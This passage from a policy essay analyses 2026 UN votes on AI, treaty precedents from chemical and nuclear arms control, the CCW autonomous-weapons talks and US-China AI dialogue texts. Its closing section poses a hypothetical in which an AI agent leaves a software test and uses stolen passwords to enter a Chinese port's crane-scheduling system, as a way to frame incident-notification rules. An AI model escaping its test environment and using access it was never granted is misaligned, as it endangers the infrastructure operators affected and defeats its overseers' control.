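Its supporters disagree about who might influence it. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country that objected to one expert could only withhold its support from the whole list, as Ukraine did. Its delegate said Russia's nominee had close links with Russian state institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns" about a conflict of interest. The Panel's rules require candidates to disclose such conflicts, but disclosure would not have resolved Ukraine's objection, since its delegate already knew about the bank.

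The United Kingdom voted in favour but wanted the experts to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. This would be a practical safeguard because forty people from different countries and disciplines will disagree about AI risks, and readers need to know whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise with one member.

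China wanted the Panel's working methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, and Iran asked the Panel to listen to developing countries. Neither request conflicts with good science, because AI's risks and benefits differ between countries. But governments that ask scientists to prioritise a subject are also trying to shape the findings. European governments have stressed independence from governments more, and CSIS found the same division in the speeches at the Panel's launch.

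The Assembly can press these points regularly, because resolution 79/325 provides for the Panel's co-chairs to brief member states up to twice a year. These briefings let governments question the experts without editing their reports. At a meeting in June 2026, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, welcomed the co-chairs (the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio), according to a United Nations transcript. The EU's speaker said its members looked forward to the first report (European Union's *EU Statement* (2026)).

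### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia's draft is about the two bodies that the Assembly had created by consensus 15 months earlier. Its stated purpose was to review their first year and confirm that member states supported them, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. China voted for it, as did Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and Brazil. The EU did not, though the draft's title alone might have suggested that it would.

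The objections were to other parts of Russia's text and to how Russia had drafted it. During the talks, other delegations accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Dialogue summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his team had removed the most contentious passages. The final draft still affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI, which is close to what Fu had wanted to highlight in 2024. It also endorsed technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty".

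The opponents did not all object to the same thing:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks on it had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
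- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.

The American complaint is at least partly about open-source AI. The Chinese resolution of 2024 noted both the benefits and the risks of open models and added the phrase "among other methods and business models", which let every country interpret the text as including its own industry's approach. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so a UN text that favours openness would also favour them.

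Some states that did not vote no also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Cuba was more supportive and said developing countries needed a role in writing the rules as well as in using the technology.

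The 57 votes against the November text do not mean that 57 governments oppose a UN role in AI. Only the United States and Paraguay, both among the 57, had voted against the Panel's members in February. The other 55 had supported the appointments, abstained or not voted. Some of them may have opposed the November text simply because Russia wrote it during its war in Ukraine, with North Korea as a co-sponsor.

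Chumakov said that Russia had not set out to split the consensus on AI. If so, it misjudged the other delegations, because the draft passed with the support of only 43% of those taking part, compared with 97% in February. The value of General Assembly texts as norms depends on how many governments support them, so a resolution that passes by 79 votes to 57 against the wishes of the United States and Europe carries much less weight than either of the 2024 texts.

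### How far agreement has shrunk

The United States and China formally agree on AI at the UN less than they used to. They accepted three AI texts between March 2024 and August 2025, but have disagreed on both of the main decisions since then.

Support for the wording of the norms has lasted better. When the American delegate objected in February, she attacked the UN's new bodies and defended sovereignty, but she did not withdraw support for safe and trustworthy AI. Russia's draft asks states to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, in wording very close to a sentence in the American resolution of 2024. That sentence has wide support, but North Korea is among the draft's sponsors and evidently does not expect it to change much at home.

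The United States and China increasingly disagree about what the UN should do with these norms. The Biden administration objected to new UN bodies in private while negotiating texts with China in public, whereas the Trump administration objects in public and asks for votes. China has supported all five decisions, and it now votes for a central UN role that its own 2024 resolution did not include. The two governments always differed on the UN's role, but in 2024 they chose wording that avoided the question.

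Supporters of the common view credit the UN with norm-setting partly because China takes part fully, and the votes confirm that it does. But the consensus broke down despite China's participation once the United States had turned against the UN's role. A norm about advanced AI needs support from the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and that support has varied with the administration. The UN can therefore produce principles that both powers accept, but so far it has done so only when the texts required little of either country and the United States was willing to let them pass.

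The full Assembly's vote on Russia's draft is unlikely to change this, since the same governments will be voting. A better test will come in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings". Unlike the Geneva summary, these will need delegations to accept them at least partly. The 2024 American text, which China co-sponsored, already encourages testing before release and the reporting of incidents. If the two governments cannot agree to repeat even that language, agreement at the UN will have weakened on norms as well as on institutions.

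## Can UN forums write detailed security rules?

General Assembly resolutions on AI are vague, but governments have written inspection rules in other UN-linked bodies. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, two of the most detailed arms control texts, before its present deadlock. The Conference sets its own rules and is formally separate from the UN, but it reports to the General Assembly and UN staff run its meetings. It made decisions by consensus when it negotiated those treaties, as it does now.

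### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Conference set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980. Four years later it began a "rolling text", a draft in which delegates put disputed words in brackets and removed the brackets as they agreed. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992.

The treaty starts with a broad rule. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in quantities that fit the purpose. Three lists, called schedules, then set measurable duties:

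- Schedule 1 holds nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A country may keep at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 includes ingredients with some commercial uses. A plant that handles more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas, must declare it.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those making more than 200 tonnes.

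A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The treaty organisation's 41-member council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the treaty sets deadlines, in hours, for the inspectors to reach the site's perimeter and get inside.

Diplomats could not have written the Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules alone. Chemists and military specialists worked on the lists of controlled chemicals, chemical companies advised on what inspectors could see without learning trade secrets, and governments rehearsed inspections at their own plants.

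Washington and Moscow settled many of the political questions between themselves. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, which the Soviet Union rejected until 1987. The two governments agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their chemical weapons stockpiles and visit each other's sites, and in 1990 they signed a deal to destroy most of the weapons. In 1991 President George H.W. Bush gave up the American demand to keep 2% of the stockpile until every country with chemical weapons had joined the treaty. By then the United States had become worried about foreign inspectors visiting its own secret sites and wanted weaker challenge inspections than it had first proposed.

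The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, though the bilateral destruction deal never did. It has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

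### The test ban treaties

Work on a full nuclear test ban shows how a consensus forum can prepare technical terms long before governments are ready to negotiate. In 1976 the Conference's predecessor accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, mostly seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, had to work out how countries could share earthquake data to detect underground explosions, but they had no mandate to negotiate a ban. They designed a network, tested it in international trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third trial in 1995 that became the prototype for the treaty's monitoring system.

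While the seismologists worked, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated among themselves over a full ban from 1977 to 1980. They made progress on seismic stations and inspections but produced no treaty. The Conference on Disarmament started its own negotiations in January 1994.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in a UN-linked forum, lists 337 monitoring facilities by location. They include 170 seismic stations, 11 that monitor the oceans for explosions, 60 that detect very low sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. If the data look suspicious, a member can request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The inspection needs 30 votes on a 51-member council, which has four days to decide. The United States and China, the two countries that now lead in AI, agreed on the 30-vote threshold shortly before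 the talks ended. China had wanted a higher threshold than the one in the chair's draft.

The nuclear powers also settled what the treaty would forbid. Some had wanted an exception for very small explosions, but France and the United States rejected any exception in August 1995, and the others followed. The treaty therefore bans every nuclear explosion, but it does not define "nuclear explosion". In 2019 American officials said Russia had probably carried out tests that broke this standard.

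India blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. It wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it objected to a clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

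Bypassing India's objection saved the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty still cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have never ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The technical work proved easier than ratification. The monitoring network already operates provisionally and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

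The partial test ban of 1963 appears to be a success for small groups. Talks among 17 states in Geneva had stalled over inspections. The United States asked for seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. American, British and Soviet negotiators then met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on a treaty ten days later.

But the same three powers had already negotiated from 1958 to 1962 and failed. The Moscow talks in 1963 were quick because the three governments left underground tests out of the ban, which avoided the technical problem that the seismologists later spent nearly 20 years on. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspections and fits into five short articles. Testing continued underground for decades, and France and China, which were developing their own weapons,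 did not join.

### Autonomous weapons, from 2014 to 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has also produced measurable rules. In 1996 its members revised their protocol on landmines and added a technical annex. Anti-personnel mines must produce a signal on a metal detector at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. No more than one in ten mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined the revised protocol. It has no inspections, and it let states delay some requirements for nine years. In 1997, governments that found it too weak wrote a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN, and none of those four countries has joined the ban.

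Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, in 2014. They moved the discussions to a formal group of government experts in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which include human responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

At the five-yearly review conference in 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating new law but failed to get agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct got little support. The conference settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings in 2022.

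Under a new, more concrete mandate in 2023, the experts had to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025) and adopt their report by consensus. They could therefore draft what rules might contain without deciding whether those rules would be binding.

Russia used procedure to slow the work. At the annual CCW meeting in November 2024, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). The delegates met informally instead.

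### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026. A week later, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements for the committee preparing the review conference. His summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to it. They require human control and judgement, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

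The group had failed for years to settle on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working document, covered a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "can" is important. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that the final wording depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered and declined proposals based on what its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the description by selling a weapon mainly for another purpose.

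He also explained that the description covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general category, but may not cover one that soldiers send against a particular formation they have identified. 128 states accepted this careful legal and technical drafting by consensus. The American delegate praised it as a flexible and clear account of what sets these weapons apart.

But the elements supply little more than a definition when compared with the six parts of the invented hospital agreement. They set no numerical threshold or reporting deadline, and nothing in the chair's summary lets one state inspect another's weapons.

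The text had been stronger before the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions. The group removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to systems being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours on revisions and removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified. Each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

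Those cuts are the best evidence that UN delegates have the skill to handle technical terms. The draft already contained terms that engineers could have turned into tests, such as reliability and traceability, and the two delegations with the most lawyers removed them.

Some states accepted the report only as they interpreted it. Turkey said that "must" in the text reflects a state's existing duties, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. It also said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted negotiations to start from what remained.

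The same preparatory meeting showed how differently the major military powers saw the next step:

- Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that existing law was enough, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
- The United States wanted a mandate of several years, smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.
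- India wanted enough time for further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.
- France said the next mandate could be one to negotiate, but that it would accept something less if others could not agree to that.

All of them wanted the work to stay in the CCW. Russia called a move to any other forum counterproductive. It has good reason to prefer the CCW, where its consent is necessary.

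### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also opposed the first such resolution in 2023, as the United Nations record of the meeting shows, but the United States supported it.

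The United States opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, warning of "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Kratsios has made almost the same objection about civilian AI.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 states that wanted new law.

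Russia first objected to the agenda and to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so much of the week's work moved into closed informal meetings. The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators emerged with a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

In the final dispute, some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, so the parties agreed to develop an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The official term is "elaborate" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), the same verb as in the 2021 mandate. This time the parties agreed to elaborate an instrument and set a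 deadline of 2028, so they have moved a little in five years. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, A News reported. They will again decide by consensus.

Accounts differ on how isolated Russia was. In an AFP report carried by Head Topics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an unnamed diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had drawn out the talks in bad faith while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept.

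That account comes from RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which relays The Guardian's report. The article also says that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, but it lists European countries and NATO members among those ready to support a new protocol, so it doesn't clearly show where each European government stood. Some of those six countries may have let Russia object for them.

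The negotiating mandate that failed was modest. A draft that AFP saw proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, adding new rules only "where appropriate". Russia says existing law already covers these weapons, but it resisted a process for spelling out how.

### China's position

In a short statement at the September meeting, China's delegate welcomed the experts' report and supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". China expected the review conference to agree on a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. The delegate did not ask for a treaty or say what the next mandate should contain.

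Chinese officials have been somewhat clearer elsewhere. Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to a security conference in Singapore in May 2026, said that people must keep the final decision over weapons. He added that China supports a binding international instrument "when conditions are mature", according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, but did not say what those conditions were.

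RBC-Ukraine's article lists China among the states that had expressed support for a new protocol or readiness to back one, and China was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. On the public record, China is therefore closer to the majority than the United States or Russia.

In 2021 Human Rights Watch recorded China as favouring a treaty that would ban only the use of autonomous weapons, leaving states free to develop and stockpile them. A Chinese working paper the next year listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without human intervention for their whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone that could be switched off.

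China also insists on consensus, which gives it a veto over the final text. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told students in Geneva in April 2026 that rules on military AI should come through full consultation and consensus, with the UN in the lead (People's Daily Online's *中国の軍縮大使「グローバル安全保障イニシアティブ主導でAIの軍事利用に関するグローバル・ガバナンスを推進」* (2026)). While Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty, China can support one in principle without being bound by it, so its support will remain untested until they stop.

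### The forum, the numbers or the major powers

Campaigners mostly blame the forum for the lack of progress on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes its arms specialist Verity Coyle as saying some states have been "weaponizing" the consensus rule against progress. The older cases help separate the effect of this rule from other explanations.

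| Talks | States taking part | What the major powers wanted | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Test ban, 1958–62 | 3 | A ban, but they disagreed on inspections | No treaty |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 | A ban without inspections | Short treaty in ten days |
| Full test ban, 1977–80 | 3 | Progress on checks, then worsening relations | No treaty |
| Chemical weapons, 1980–92 | About 40 | A ban with inspections, from the late 1980s | Detailed treaty, in force |
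| Full test ban, 1994–96 | About 40, later 61 | A ban with monitoring | Detailed treaty, not in force |
| Autonomous weapons, 2014–26 | 128 by the end | No new binding law (United States and Russia) | Non-binding elements |

The number of states in a negotiation does not predict whether it succeeds. Three powers failed twice to agree on nuclear tests and succeeded once, when they lowered their ambitions, while about 40 states produced the two detailed treaties. But 40 is far fewer than the UN's 193 members, and nobody has negotiated inspection rules this detailed in a body where every UN member had a veto. These cases therefore show that UN-linked forums can do technical work, but not that the General Assembly could.

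The Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus both when it negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and during the decades when it produced nothing, so the consensus rule does not predict whether a forum will succeed. Attitudes in the major capitals did change. The draft convention was full of disputed passages until Moscow accepted inspections and Washington gave up its reserve stockpile. Both governments announced these concessions publicly before the negotiators finished, so the evidence of their willingness to compromise does not depend on the treaty itself.

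The consensus rule still did some harm in November 2026, because under majority voting the 98 states could probably have started negotiations that week. They might then have written a good treaty without Russia and probably without the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Such a treaty can influence countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable, but it cannot assure Washington or Moscow about what the other is building.

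A smaller forum would not have helped much. The United States and Russia removed the terms on reliability and traceability, and any small group important enough to matter would include both. Excluding Austria, Brazil and Panama would have removed the main supporters of stricter rules. American diplomats told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over such weapons that week, but still declined a binding treaty.

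The main obstacle was the unwillingness of major powers, chiefly Russia and the United States. The consensus rule came second, because it let them stop other states from going ahead inside the CCW. The number of parties mattered least.

The history still gives the common view some support. Washington and Moscow made several of the concessions on chemical weapons in direct talks, and Washington and Beijing settled between themselves how many votes a test ban inspection would need. The larger forum then brought in other countries' scientists, produced ideas that neither rival had to defend as its own, and turned bilateral deals into duties for everyone, none of which the pairs could do themselves. The bilateral chemical weapons deal of 1990 depended more on the larger treaty than the other way around.

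### Where the nuclear and chemical comparisons fail

The successful treaties dealt with things that leave physical evidence. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from other continents, and inspectors can weigh and burn a stockpile of mustard gas. A large data centre is visible from space, but a satellite image cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. A company can also copy a finished model in minutes, so a government that watched a rival delete one could not be sure that no copies remained.

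Autonomous weapons are harder still to regulate. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack one day may attack without it the next, after a software update, so an inspector who examined the drone would learn little about how its owner meant to use it in a war.

Definitions in an AI agreement would also go out of date faster than those in a chemical weapons treaty, because a chemical such as sarin has a fixed structure. When members of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed to update its lists, they agreed by consensus in November 2019 to add the Novichok family of nerve agents, 20 months after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. That was quick for a treaty with 193 members, and Russia, which Britain held responsible for the attack, joined the consensus. But AI companies release several generations of models in 20 months, and under consensus a reluctant state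 could veto each update to a threshold.

Timing helped the earlier treaties as well. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had little military use for chemical weapons. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and could maintain its arsenal with help from computer simulations. Both governments were giving up something that had become less valuable to them. The two leading AI powers, however, expect AI to become more valuable to their economies and armed forces. This is probably the most important difference, since the earlier outcomes depended on whether governments were willing to agree.

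AI companies also have different interests from chemical companies. Large chemical firms supported inspections partly because they did not want to make nerve gas, and a treaty would protect their reputation and trade. An AI company's main product, by contrast, is its most capable model. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on confidential business information are still a useful precedent, because they let inspectors into commercial plants while limiting what they may look at.

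Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI than nuclear or chemical ones. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no system of inspections. Its members spent more than six years drafting one in Geneva, again by consensus, and by 2001 their chair had produced a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the checks would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Both objections would apply at least as strongly to inspections of AI developers.

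## What the United States and China have agreed directly

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and the two countries' presidents met three times in 2026. If having few members makes it possible to agree on technical terms, these talks should have produced the most specific texts on AI so far.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva under President Joe Biden. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted. In his view, the meeting made no meaningful progress.

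A more lasting result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the commitment was new only for China. The Lima statement sets a norm but does not define control, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it. It was also easy to accept, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

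### Beijing, May 2026

After Lima, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that, during Trump's visit to Beijing that May, the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated this on 19 May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But the White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI.

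On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18 weeks.

The fact sheet is much more precise about trade. China was to buy an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028, and to address shortages of four named minerals. The two governments can agree on numbers when both want the exchange. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, calls the summit's result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. The American and Chinese accounts of the summit did not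 yet have a sentence about AI in common.

Chinese state media and commentators grew more suspicious of the United States while officials planned the dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that they expected more American controls whatever the talks produced.

### The September texts

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China,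 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump sounded less interested. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

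The two governments then published their results separately. The table compares the White House's wording, which appears in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), with the wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| Term | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
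| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who operates the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| When it opens | Not stated | Not stated |

Officials had clearly agreed on the wording in advance, unlike in May. But each version is only about 45 words long, and neither has any of the six parts of the invented hospital agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, and this was still unclear in mid-November. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that public statements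 did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The two governments disagreed slightly over what to call AI, and they handled it well. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The different names do no harm because everyone knows what they refer to. It would be a bigger problem if the governments defined "incident" differently, since one might wait for a call that the other saw no reason to make.

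On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China still saw the UN as the "main channel" and was also willing to talk with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent has described a broader agenda than either text contains. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he thought future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he added an exchange of testing methods to the list, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

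### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. This time they issued no joint text on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is the official Chinese account. The American account comes from remarks Trump and Bessent made the next day.

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese account |
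|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Trump: the two presidents will do "joint guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: both presidents agreed that people should be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Military use | Covered by Bessent's statement | Not mentioned |
| Trump's position on AI | In favour of guardrails | Not mentioned |

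KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said super intelligence "may be too super", but gave no details of the guardrails or when anyone would negotiate them. His remark was still a considerable change from September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was.

Bessent is the source for the military pledge, and he described it in three ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone strike, while the others might cover only the order that starts a campaign, after which machines could choose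 every target. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it would meet it.

Xi's own sentence about human control is broad enough to include all of these versions. But nobody can hold China to a promise that its government has not published. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was just as short, yet both countries included it in their accounts.

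The elements that the CCW's experts adopted in September are more precise on this subject, even though 128 states, including the United States and China, had to consent to them.

It is unclear whether the Dialogue met in November, because reports up to 21 November do not describe a separate session. The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and in that sense the two governments kept their promise. But a conversation between presidents does not replace a meeting where officials compare test methods or draft the rules for an alert.

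### What the Cold War agreements specified

People have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The real hotline carried text, which left time for translation and thought. Before it existed, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on the hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government would supply the other with teleprinters and a year's worth of spare parts. The line opened on 30 August, and operators sent test messages every hour so that either side would quickly notice a fault.

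The memorandum is a good precedent for rivals agreeing on precise terms. It was also easy to accept, because it regulated the equipment and left both leaders free to decide whether to send messages and what to say. The two countries' delegates to an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva signed it, so the agreement came out of a larger forum.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is closer to what an AI channel would do. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They set no numerical threshold, but a possible nuclear detonation is a fairly clear trigger.

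The most exact model is the missile-launch agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1988. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. For a submarine launch, the notice need only identify a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, which protects the submarine's position. The notices go through permanently staffed centres that the two countries agreed in 1987 to set up.

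Missile launches suit notification agreements because satellites can see them. A government that failed to notify the other would probably be caught, and one that did notify would reveal little the other could not observe. But the start of an AI incident may be visible only to one company. Still, China has accepted written notification duties before, in a 2009 agreement with Russia on missile launches.

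### An AI incident notice, step by step

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company leaves a software test and uses stolen passwords to enter the system that schedules cranes at a Chinese container port. The deadlines and thresholds below are invented, but the order of the steps follows advice from Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy. He told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

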